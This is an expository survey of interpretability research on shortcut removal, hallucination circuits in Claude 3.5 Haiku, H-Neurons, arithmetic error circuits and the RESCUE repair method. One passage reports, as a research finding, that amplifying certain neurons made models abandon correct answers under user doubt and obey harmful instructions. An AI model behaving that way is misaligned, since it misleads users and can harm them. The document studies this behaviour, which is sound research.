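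Deleting words requires someone to know that gender is the problem. SHIFT has a real advantage here because it is meant to reveal the problem, but the experiment can't show whether a person could also spot a shortcut that isn't tied to particular words. The post suggests harder tests, such as improving a deception detector or finding what makes a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) favour flattery.

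### Faster and automatic versions

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to Gemma 2 9B. They replaced SHIFT's search with CircuitLasso, which fits a linear model that predicts the profession from the features at one layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A person then reads the features with the largest weights and removes those related to gender. In the 9B model, the search took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time the person spent reading features.

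After retraining, CircuitLasso reached 96.9 per cent in that model, SHIFT 96.0, a linear classifier restricted to a few autoencoder features 95.0, and the concept bottleneck 94.7. On the worst group, all four were within about a point of one another. SHIFT's clear lead in Pythia had almost disappeared in the largest model, perhaps because little room for improvement was left.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders, in which a program chooses the features to ablate. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which uses the same test, gives the score as

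$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy on balanced data and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ belongs to a classifier trained on such data. For comparison, the Pythia result without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. The automatic version tests how well an autoencoder isolates a known signal, so it leaves out SHIFT's main attraction, the chance to discover an unknown one.

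Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 autoencoders. The usual measures, based on how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs its input from few active features, didn't reliably predict how useful it was. Matryoshka autoencoders scored slightly worse than other designs on those measures but were the best at removing shortcuts. On several of the benchmark's other tasks, simpler methods beat autoencoders.

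Feature absorption is a known fault that matters when ablating features by their labels. A feature for words starting with S may be active on 95 per cent of such words but inactive on the rest, because more specific features are active instead. Similarly, removing a feature that looks like "female pronouns" could leave some of the gender signal in place.

The best way to choose features also depends on the bias. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions in Gemma 2 9B by ablating features with a large estimated effect on the output. The model could still recognise the demographics associated with names. For stereotypes about education, choosing features by their correlation with the demographic group worked better.

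ShortcutProbe does not need a person to read features. It collects images from different classes for which a classifier predicts the same class, and learns which directions in the final embedding lead to that prediction. It then retrains the last layer so that those directions no longer predict the class. This needs no labels for the shortcut, but it needs held-out images that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier would make very few mistakes on the ambiguous set, so ShortcutProbe would have little to learn from there, but SHIFT can still be used.

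### Where a shortcut sits in the network

In the biography classifiers, the language model already represented gender, and only the linear layer learned to rely on it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied image classifiers in which every layer could learn the shortcut. They stamped pictures with a digit that indicated the class, placed birds on matching backgrounds, and selected photographs of celebrities so that hair colour correlated with gender. They split each of four networks into six blocks, the last being the final linear layer.

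For each shortcut, they trained one network on clean data and one on skewed data. They also trained hybrids, in which some blocks learned from clean data and the rest from skewed data. The damage is the fully skewed network's extra error on clean test images.

Training only the last layer on skewed data produced at most 0.6 per cent of the damage in the digit and bird tests, and up to 17.5 per cent in the celebrity test. Training only that layer on clean data instead removed 67 to 88 per cent of the damage. Earlier blocks have to represent the shortcut before the last layer can rely on it, but they still keep most of the information needed for the right answer. This helps explain why changing a classifier's last layer can remove so much of the damage.

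No single block accounted for a whole shortcut, and different shortcuts entered at different blocks. In a small vision transformer, the digit entered mainly in the second and third blocks, while the shortcut in the celebrity photographs entered mostly in the fifth block of all four networks. A method that always edits the same layer would therefore miss some shortcuts.

### Heads that switch to the true rule

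A network can also stop relying on a shortcut during training. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number. They varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training, then tested each model on sequences where the shortcut always gave the wrong answer. The table gives the share of 30 runs in which a model at some point answered all the test sequences correctly.

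| Training examples that fit the shortcut | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

At 50 per cent, the shortcut is no better than guessing, so models that fail there have not learned the true rule. At 90 per cent, both kinds of model quickly learn the shortcut, but many of the larger ones later stop relying on it. Chou and Hoang suggest that once a model has mastered the examples that fit the shortcut, those examples produce almost no gradient, so the remaining tenth dominates training. In the larger models, the gradient from that tenth ended up about 17 times as large as the gradient from the other examples.

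Early in training, the heads attended mainly to the largest number. In the runs that succeeded, they later did so less, and their outputs began to encode whether numbers were odd or even. Chou and Hoang counted a head as following the true rule if ablating it lowered accuracy both on sequences where the shortcut worked and on those where it failed, and if patching its output between the two kinds of sequence transferred the performance. When two-layer models first passed the test, at least 96 per cent of their heads met both conditions.

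The switch wasn't always permanent. With stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 larger models passed the test at some point, but 15 of those 21 later went back to using the shortcut. A circuit found at one point in training may therefore disappear later.

This evidence is correlational, since Chou and Hoang didn't alter the gradients to see whether the heads would still switch. The advantage of a second layer also reversed on one of their other tasks. If their explanation is right, a model needs some examples that contradict the shortcut to stop relying on it. The ambiguous set of biographies contains none, so training longer on it probably wouldn't make the classifier stop using gender.

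## How a language model comes to invent an answer

The biography classifiers used gender as a shortcut to predict a person's profession. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024, seems to use a shortcut too, judging whether it can answer a question by how familiar the name in it is. When the name is familiar but the model doesn't have the fact, it may invent an answer, which researchers call a hallucination. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces one such case.

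### Declining by default

Training a model only to continue text encourages guessing. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball", although Batkin is fictitious. When they asked about his sport as a user would, it replied that it was sorry but could find no record of him. Fine-tuning for conversation had suppressed the guess.

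The researchers attribute this to three groups of features, whose names they chose. "Can't answer" features promote the apology. They are on by default because features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant activate them directly. "Unknown name" features strengthen the "can't answer" features. A general feature for first names activates the "unknown name" features, so the model also treats names as unfamiliar by default. On the Batkin question, other features promoted the name of a sport, but the "can't answer" features promoted the apology more strongly.

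"Known answer" features inhibit the "can't answer" features. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated the "known answer" features and directly inhibited the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

Haiku invented an answer when the researchers asked it for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly. On this account, Karpathy's name was familiar enough to inhibit the "can't answer" features even though the model had no paper of his to name, and once it had started to answer, it made a plausible guess. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the study, none of those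 features were active and Haiku declined to answer.

### How an attribution graph is built

Lindsey and colleagues found these groups with attribution graphs, which show how features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains how to build these graphs.

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

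$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ are the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the estimated MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to 0.

2. Run the original model on the prompt. Record where each attention head attends and the factors by which the model rescales its activations, and freeze both at those values.
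3. Add an error node wherever the transcoder's estimate differs from the real MLP output. The node supplies the missing amount. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains it.
4. Calculate the edges. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a weight that adds up all the direct routes between them, including those through the frozen attention heads:

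$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

5. Prune the graph. Take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to add up to 1, so that inputs of +3 and −1 become 0.75 and 0.25. Multiply these shares along every path to the output and add up the paths to get each node's influence. Keep the nodes that carry roughly 80 per cent of the influence, then drop the weakest of the remaining edges.
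6. Label the surviving features and group similar ones by hand. Then change these groups in the original model to test whether the graph's predictions hold.

Step 2 freezes the attention patterns and rescaling factors. This makes the effects linear, so the total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

The error nodes have to correct a large reconstruction error. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. In a smaller 18-layer model, replacing the MLP layers without adding error nodes preserved the top prediction on only half of a set of test prompts. With the error nodes added, the rebuilt model reproduces the original's output exactly on the chosen prompt. But it can still do so through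 a different computation, so the graph is a hypothesis until step 6.

### A three-node example

This example uses invented numbers and a graph with only three features, "assistant", "known answer" and "can't answer". The "assistant" feature always has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to "can't answer", which gives an edge of +2. The "known answer" feature has a weight of −0.8 to "can't answer", and its activation depends on the name. The "can't answer" feature is active if its inputs add up to more than 0.

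| Name in the question | Activation of "known answer" | Edge from "known answer" | Total input to "can't answer" | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | 0 | 0 | +2.0 | declines |
| Jordan | 10 | −8.0 | −6.0 | answers |
| Karpathy | 3 | −2.4 | −0.4 | answers |

Karpathy's name activates the "known answer" feature less than a third as strongly as Jordan's, but still enough to switch off the "can't answer" feature. The total input to "can't answer" does not depend on whether the model has the fact. If a researcher lowers the activation of "known answer" from 3 to 1, that total becomes 2 − 0.8 = +1.2 and the model declines to answer.

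Attribution graphs can miss the cause of an invented answer because they normally include only active features. The graph for Karpathy would leave out the "can't answer" node, even though the model invents an answer because that node is inactive. Lindsey and colleagues therefore had to compare pairs of prompts, such as those about Jordan and Batkin, to find features that were active for only one.

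### Switching refusals on and off

The researchers then changed each group of features in Haiku itself. The next table gives results from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Strengths are multiples of a group's normal activation. A negative strength pushes the features below zero, which is a larger change than ablation.

| Question about | Group changed | Strength | Probability of the first word |
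|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | none | – | start of an apology 99.7% |
| Batkin | "known answer" | +5 | "Chess" 51%, apology 9% |
| Batkin | "can't answer" | −10 | "Chess" 39% |
| Batkin | "unknown name" | −20 | "Chess" 88% |
| Jordan | none | – | "Basketball" 99.9% |
| Jordan | "can't answer" | +20 | apology 54%, "Basketball" 34% |
| Jordan | "known answer" | −20 | mostly words such as "Hypothetical" |
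| Jordan | "unknown name" | +20 | "Basketball" 99% |

On the Batson question, raising the "known answer" features to +5 made Haiku describe him as the author of several papers, but it still did not name one. At +15 it invented a famous work, "The Batson Principle", about ethics in business. Strongly inhibiting the same features on the Karpathy question eventually made the model decline to answer.

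Most of these results fit the account, but the one in the last row of the table does not. Removing the "unknown name" features stops the apology for Batkin, yet adding them doesn't produce one for Jordan. Perhaps the features for Jordan inhibit "can't answer" so strongly by other routes that "unknown name" can't overcome the inhibition. Lindsey and colleagues take this failure, and the large strengths they needed elsewhere, as signs that they found only part of the mechanism. Changing a feature by twenty times its normal activation can also have effects that the feature never has in ordinary use, much like the spoofing that Li and Janson distinguished from deletion.

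The evidence that a misfire causes real hallucinations is weaker than the evidence for the switch. It comes from a single question about Karpathy, so it doesn't show how many invented answers arise this way. The researchers are also cautious about claiming that Haiku knows what it knows. The features could reflect a deeper record of the model's knowledge, or only a guess based on how familiar a name is, and the Karpathy case favours the second explanation.

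### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successes and describe their cases as a biased sample. Even a successful graph explains only a small fraction of what the model does on the prompt.

Attention is the largest gap in these graphs. Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why it attended there. When the researchers asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks text following "(B)". It did not show how the model picked out 1945, which is what needed explaining. A graph of the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small would have the same gap, since most of that circuit consists of heads that steer the attention of other heads.

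Error nodes can also hide the cause of a behavior. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malicious code, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

A graph also describes only one prompt, because the attention patterns and the errors change with every input. Prompts with the same completion don't always share features either. Twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" had no "say 'during'" feature in common. The weights between features don't depend on the prompt, but with millions of features, many of these weights connect pairs that are never active together. *Circuit Tracing* calls this interference. Filtering it out by how often features are active together risks discarding the inhibition that the hallucination account depends on, where one feature's activity keeps another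 inactive.

The graphs predict the effects of a change better in nearby layers than in distant ones. One layer after a change to the activations, the shift in the rebuilt model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the shift in the original. The two shifts differed more in later layers, so interventions on the original model remain essential.

### Open tools and a different default

Claude's weights are private, so outside researchers can't repeat the Haiku experiments. In May 2025, participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme, working with the group Decode Research, released *circuit-tracer*, a library for building attribution graphs on open models (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The library calculates the graph's edges, displays the graph in a browser and lets users test it by setting features to chosen values. The website Neuronpedia hosts an interactive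 version.

According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, the library first supported Gemma 2 2B and a small Llama model, and later Qwen3 4B. It began with a separate transcoder for each layer, then added cross-layer transcoders. The research group EleutherAI released its own library, Attribute. Researchers have since used attribution graphs to look for reasoning errors as well.

Anthropic's team also worked on the attention patterns that attribution graphs had left unexplained. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains these patterns by dividing the match between a head's query and key among pairs of features, one at the query's position and one at the key's. It then adds the results to attribution graphs. Other follow-ups on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread examine interference weights and a new kind of transcoder built from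 a sparse mixture of linear transforms.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) challenges the hallucination account more directly. The study used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to search for what distinguishes refusals from wrong answers. It found one feature that produces the opening word of a refusal and carries the causal effect, but for wrong answers it found only features for topics, phrasing and the format of an attempted answer. These models therefore seem to attempt an answer by default. An invented answer would then be an attempt made without the fact, and would not require an inhibitory switch to misfire.

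This reverses the account for Haiku and earlier results on Gemma 2, where Ferrando and colleagues found features for familiar names that suppress a default refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* suggests that the default depends on training after the initial stage. Haiku's behaviour fits that explanation, since it guessed "Pickleball" when the prompt was not formatted as a conversation. The familiar-name account may therefore apply only to models that have learned to decline by default.

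### Neurons that predict invented answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for hallucination in single neurons instead of learned features. They asked each of six models trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining. GPT-4o marked the words that contained the answer. For each neuron $j$ in an MLP layer, the researchers then measured its contribution to the layer's output at those words:

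$$\text{CETT}_j = \frac{\lVert h^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the layer's whole output and $h^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$. If $h$ has length 10 and $h^{(j)}$ has length 0.2, the neuron scores 0.02.

A linear classifier learned to recognise wrong answers from these scores, with a penalty that drove most of its weights to zero. Its negative examples were correct answers and the words around both kinds of answer, so that it wouldn't select neurons that respond to answers or text in general. The H-Neurons are the neurons with positive weights. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the accuracy of classifiers that use random neurons, and the second is the accuracy of classifiers that use the same number of H-Neurons. The last column is for questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name.

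| Model | Share of neurons | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Made-up things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.035% | 61.7 / 78.4% | 59.4 / 75.5% | 80.9 / 91.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.001% | 61.1 / 81.0% | 52.8 / 69.5% | 57.4 / 86.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.010% | 62.0 / 76.9% | 56.0 / 71.0% | 56.9 / 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.018% | 65.2 / 83.6% | 61.8 / 72.0% | 58.2 / 95.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002% | 56.1 / 70.1% | 52.9 / 66.0% | 50.6 / 43.1% |
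| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001% | 68.4 / 82.7% | 66.9 / 74.3% | 69.6 / 96.7% |

In Gemma 3 4B, the H-Neurons make up about 35 of 348,160 neurons. H-Neurons did better than random neurons in every case except Llama 3.1 8B's answers about made-up things, where they did worse.

To find out what H-Neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon a correct answer when the user doubted it, and obey harmful instructions. The rise was not always steady. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the tendency to give in to a doubting user first grew and then shrank. The researchers conclude that H-Neurons promote "over-compliance", of which inventing an answer is one form.

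Gao and colleagues also trace the H-Neurons to the initial training. Classifiers built on the fine-tuned models still detected wrong answers in the models before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning had changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. However, the researchers concede that suppressing or amplifying these neurons isn't enough to control hallucination.

### Prediction without a unique location

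In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They again found neurons that distinguished right answers from wrong ones, nine for trivia questions (AUC 0.811) and eight for biomedical questions (AUC 0.974).

Suppressing the nine neurons, however, lowered the share of correct trivia answers from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, whereas suppressing a circuit that causes errors should raise it. The drop is weaker evidence against such a circuit than it seems, because the scoring counted refusals as incorrect. If suppression turned wrong answers into refusals, the score would stay the same, and if it also turned some right answers into refusals, the score would fall. That would fit Gao and colleagues' view that the neurons promote answering in general. But suppression might also have damaged the model's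 general ability, a possibility Cavus and colleagues didn't test.

The classifier's choice of neurons is also partly arbitrary. Of the 22 neurons it selected across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron it left out. When two neurons rise and fall together, a classifier with a penalty on its weights can keep either one and drop the other. With a different penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the same neurons ranked at the top. No neuron was selected for all three sets.

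Whether the classifiers work on a new subject depends on how different it is from the one they were trained on. In Cavus and colleagues' tests, the classifier trained on trivia reached an AUC of 0.868 on biomedical questions, while the one trained on biomedical questions reached only 0.626 on trivia. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested a wider range of subjects, including law, finance, moral reasoning and vulnerabilities in code. Across five models, the average AUC fell from 0.783 within a subject to 0.563 on a different one, which is not much better than guessing. It now looks unlikely that a single set of neurons accounts for all hallucinations.

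### Where the two accounts agree

The Haiku study and *H-Neurons* both attribute invented answers partly to a failure to hold back, and not only to a missing fact. In both accounts, the model learns to guess during initial training, and later training doesn't remove that tendency. Haiku's fine-tuning seems to have added a way of declining to answer.

But the two studies probably describe different parts of the process. Gao and colleagues left refusals out of their training data, so their classifier learned what separates wrong answers from right ones, whereas the Haiku circuit governs whether the model answers at all. H-Neurons are also unlikely to be the same as the "known answer" features. Those features are more active for Jordan, where the answer is right, than for Karpathy, where it is wrong, so a classifier trained to detect wrong answers would tend not to select them.

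Neither study tested the components the other identified. To compare them directly, researchers could take an open model that declines questions about unfamiliar names, amplify its H-Neurons on such questions, and check whether the "can't answer" features weaken before the model starts inventing answers. If those features stay active while the model invents an answer, the H-Neurons must act through a separate mechanism.

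## Finding and repairing arithmetic and reasoning mistakes

Arithmetic is a natural place to look for error circuits. A prompt such as "226 − 68 =" contains everything the model needs, so a mistake has to arise in the computation. A model that invents the title of a paper, by contrast, doesn't have the fact the user wants.

### Many narrow rules instead of one method

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the arithmetic circuit in four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, using activation patching on problems that the models got right. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, and faithfulness stayed high with only about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of those layers.

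Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern in the numbers rather than subtracting one from another, and many directly raise the logits of answers that fit the pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it promotes numbers in that range. Together, such neurons can pick out an exact answer. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another does the same for numbers from 140 to 160, and a third for numbers ending in 8. Only 158, the right answer to 226 − 68, gets all three increases.

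Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to a rule of this kind. Zeroing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy on other problems generally fell less.

The researchers then compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain the errors. But the combined support from those neurons for the right answer was slightly weaker. If weak support is the usual cause, many arithmetic mistakes can't be repaired by removing a circuit, because no part of the model promotes the wrong answer. The evidence is thin, since the difference was small and the researchers measured support only for the right answer. They suspect that better arithmetic will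 require changes to training or architecture rather than adjustments to a finished model.

### Why a model overlooks a wrong sum

A model can also fail to notice a mistake that it would not make itself. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, gave four small models a word problem with a worked solution and asked whether the solution was valid. Some solutions contradicted themselves, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Average accuracy on such errors ranged from about 60 per cent in Qwen 2.5 1.5B to 99 per cent in the version of that model trained for mathematics. When the solution repeated the wrong number ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"), Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy was only 12 per cent. Yet all four models always gave the right sum when they completed it themselves.

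Bertolazzi and colleagues used EAP to find the circuit that detects errors. It contains attention heads in the lower and middle layers that attend strongly from one number to the other when their digits match. These "consistency heads" check whether the two numbers agree, but not whether the sum is right. The circuit that calculates the sum lies mostly in higher layers, the only ones where a probe could read the correct result, so the check happens before the model has computed the right sum.

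To test this explanation, the researchers took the residual stream at layer 22, at the first digit of the stated sum, and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 points, with little loss on solutions that contradicted themselves. The experiments cover only sums of two single-digit numbers, but they give a clear case of a failure that researchers can locate but can't repair by removing a part, because every part works as usual and the information arrives too late.

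### Judging a step from its attribution graph

Language models usually solve longer problems by writing out their reasoning in steps. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to use the activity inside Llama 3.1 8B to tell right steps from wrong ones.

1. Train a transcoder for each MLP layer and put it in that layer's place.
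2. At the last token of each written step, build and prune an attribution graph like those for Claude 3.5 Haiku.
3. Reduce the graph to a list of statistics. Some summarise the whole graph, such as the number of active features and the probability of the top token. Others describe the nodes, such as their average activation and how they are spread over the layers, or the graph's shape, such as its density and the length of the shortest path from prompt to output.
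4. Train a classifier, made up of many small decision trees, to predict from these statistics whether the step is correct.

The researchers used logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and school-level word problems from the GSM8K collection. A larger language model labelled each step as right or wrong. For the logical and arithmetic expressions, a program also checked the labels, and the researchers kept only the steps on which the model and the program agreed. They dropped every step after the first mistake, because it is unclear whether a correct calculation with a wrong number should count as right.

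The table gives each method's AUC. The best baseline in each row uses only the model's output logits, while the probes use its activations, averaged over the step.

| Task | Wrong steps | Best baseline | Probes | Graph statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.2% | 0.588 | 0.529–0.536 | 0.759 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 1.2% | 0.765 | 0.542–0.544 | 0.925 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.626 | 0.559–0.560 | 0.702 |

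The graph statistics perform best by a wide margin on every task, but wrong steps are so rare that even an AUC of 0.925 means many false alarms. To catch 95 per cent of the wrong arithmetic steps, the classifier would have to flag 37 per cent of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of the 120 mistakes and flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only about 3 per cent of its warnings would be right. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a research tool, since building a graph for every step takes far too much computation for routine checking.

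Most of the signal comes from features other than the graph's shape. On arithmetic, leaving out the shape statistics lowered the AUC from 0.925 to 0.909, while leaving out the node statistics lowered it to 0.883. On GSM8K, a graph built before the model had written a step predicted the step's correctness just as well (0.703) as one built afterwards, so the classifier may partly be detecting hard problems rather than faulty steps on that dataset.

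A classifier trained on one task also works poorly on another. On GSM8K, the one trained on arithmetic had an AUC of 0.570, below the simple baseline, and the one trained on logical expressions had 0.444, worse than guessing. Compared with the single-task classifiers, a classifier trained on all three tasks did nearly as well on arithmetic (0.905) and slightly better on GSM8K (0.706), but much worse on logical expressions (0.652). These results are evidence against a general signature of faulty reasoning. Researchers would need labelled mistakes from every kind of task they wanted to check.

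*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) applies the same idea to answers based on retrieved documents and reports that correct answers have deeper and better-connected attribution graphs. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues instead build graphs from the model's written reasoning, with an edge wherever one step depends on another. On difficult science questions, these graphs predicted whether the final answer was right with 65 to 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 to 66 per cent for a simple baseline. But the method detected only about 8 per cent of the hallucinated steps, so the structure of the written reasoning is a poor guide to which step is false.

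### Correcting a step by changing one feature

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct two mistakes. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then wrote 7 × 14 = 98, skipping the addition of 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers returned to that step and set the feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

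The other problem was −(5 + (4 × 9)). The model reached 41 correctly but then subtracted it from −1 to get −42. Increasing the activity of a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead, which gave −41.

The corrected solution in the first example still ends with 7 × 21, so the multiplication feature was active one step too early rather than faulty. Because the feature is in the last layer, changing it affects which operation the model writes next but can't explain why the model was about to multiply. The two examples are good evidence that these features influence the written step, but they don't show how often such corrections work, since the researchers present individual cases and no success rate.

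### How RESCUE finds and retrains a circuit

RESCUE, the method for which Liu and colleagues defined error circuits, aims to repair mistakes permanently. It searches the MLP layers of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, which it treats as sets of rows from the layers' weight matrices. Each MLP layer has three of these matrices, and each row computes one number in its matrix's output. Each model has about a million such rows.

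1. Run the model on many problems. Its correct solutions form the clean set. For each wrong solution, have another language model correct the mistake while changing as little as possible. These corrected solutions form the error set.
2. Freeze the weights and learn a mask that closes some rows, which means setting their output to zero. The search looks for a mask that makes the corrected solutions more likely without making the clean ones less likely.
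3. Refine the mask by reinforcement learning on solutions that the masked model writes itself.
4. Reopen closed rows in groups, starting with those that the mask closes least firmly. Leave a group open if accuracy on both sets holds up. The rows that remain closed are the error circuit.
5. Ablate the circuit and measure accuracy on the error set and on other problems.
6. Return to the original model and train only the weights in those rows, using the corrected solutions. The finished model still uses every row in the circuit, but with new weights.

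In step 2, the search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_2 \bar m + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sens}}$$

The first two terms measure how badly the masked model predicts the corrected and the clean solutions. The average mask value $\bar m$ is 1 when every row is open, so the third term encourages closing rows, up to a fixed limit in each matrix. The last term favours closing rows when this helps the correction, and keeping open the rows that clean answers depend on. The mask values change gradually, but the model always runs with each row fully open or fully closed, so the search tests the same kind of ablation as step 5.

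Step 3 is needed because a model that predicts the next word of a corrected solution always has correct text in front of it. When it writes a solution itself, an early slip can lead to later ones. The masked model therefore writes four solutions to each problem. Each gets a score $r_k$ for its final answer and the quality of its reasoning, which another language model judges. The method compares each score with the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$:

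$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{s}$$

If the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the four values of $A$ are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The method then adjusts the mask to make the first two solutions more likely and the last two less likely. If all four scores are equal, this comparison provides no signal, and the method relies more on the corrected solution.

### What the repairs achieved

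For each model, Liu and colleagues chose five GSM8K problems that it got wrong. They had a language model write 100 variants of each problem, with different names, numbers and settings but the same solution method. The next table gives accuracy before and after they ablated the circuit for each set of variants. The last column gives accuracy on reworded versions of the same problems, where they ablated the same circuit without a new search.

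| Model | Type of problem | Rows closed | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Misleading premise | 0.32% | 2 → 93% | 28 → 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | Tracking a changing state | 0.31% | 1 → 91% | 17 → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | Average without the lowest score | 0.26% | 4 → 94% | 3 → 16% |
| Qwen3-8B | Total of shrinking groups | 0.44% | 2 → 76% | 1 → 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | Working back from an increase | 0.39% | 0 → 91% | 0 → 23% |
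| Llama 3.1 8B | Distance from a running target | 0.62% | 1 → 95% | 25 → 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Converting scales | 0.74% | 36 → 92% | 35 → 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Percentage risk | 0.60% | 6 → 95% | 26 → 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unit price and total cost | 0.63% | 31 → 95% | 42 → 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fees and change | 0.60% | 24 → 94% | 15 → 75% |

The ablations did little harm elsewhere. Accuracy on GSM8K's own test questions stayed at or above its original level in all ten cases. When the researchers repaired the five patterns one after another in the same model, no repair lost more than eight points after later ones were made.

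A mixed set of GSM8K mistakes was harder. Ablating about 1.5 per cent of the rows raised accuracy on that set from 0 to 50.5 per cent in Qwen and from 6 to 69 per cent in Llama. Training those rows then raised it to 53.5 per cent in Qwen and 75.5 per cent in Llama. The table below compares the trained models with two alternatives. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, trains a small addition to the model's weights, here without locating anything first. "First search only" trains the rows found in step 2, without reinforcement learning or reopening.

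| Method | Qwen: GSM8K | Qwen: eight other tests | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 66.6% | 73% | 62.4% |
| LoRA | 88% | 66.8% | 50% | 56.6% |
| First search only | 87% | 65.0% | 73% | 60.0% |
| RESCUE | 91% | 66.6% | 77% | 61.3% |

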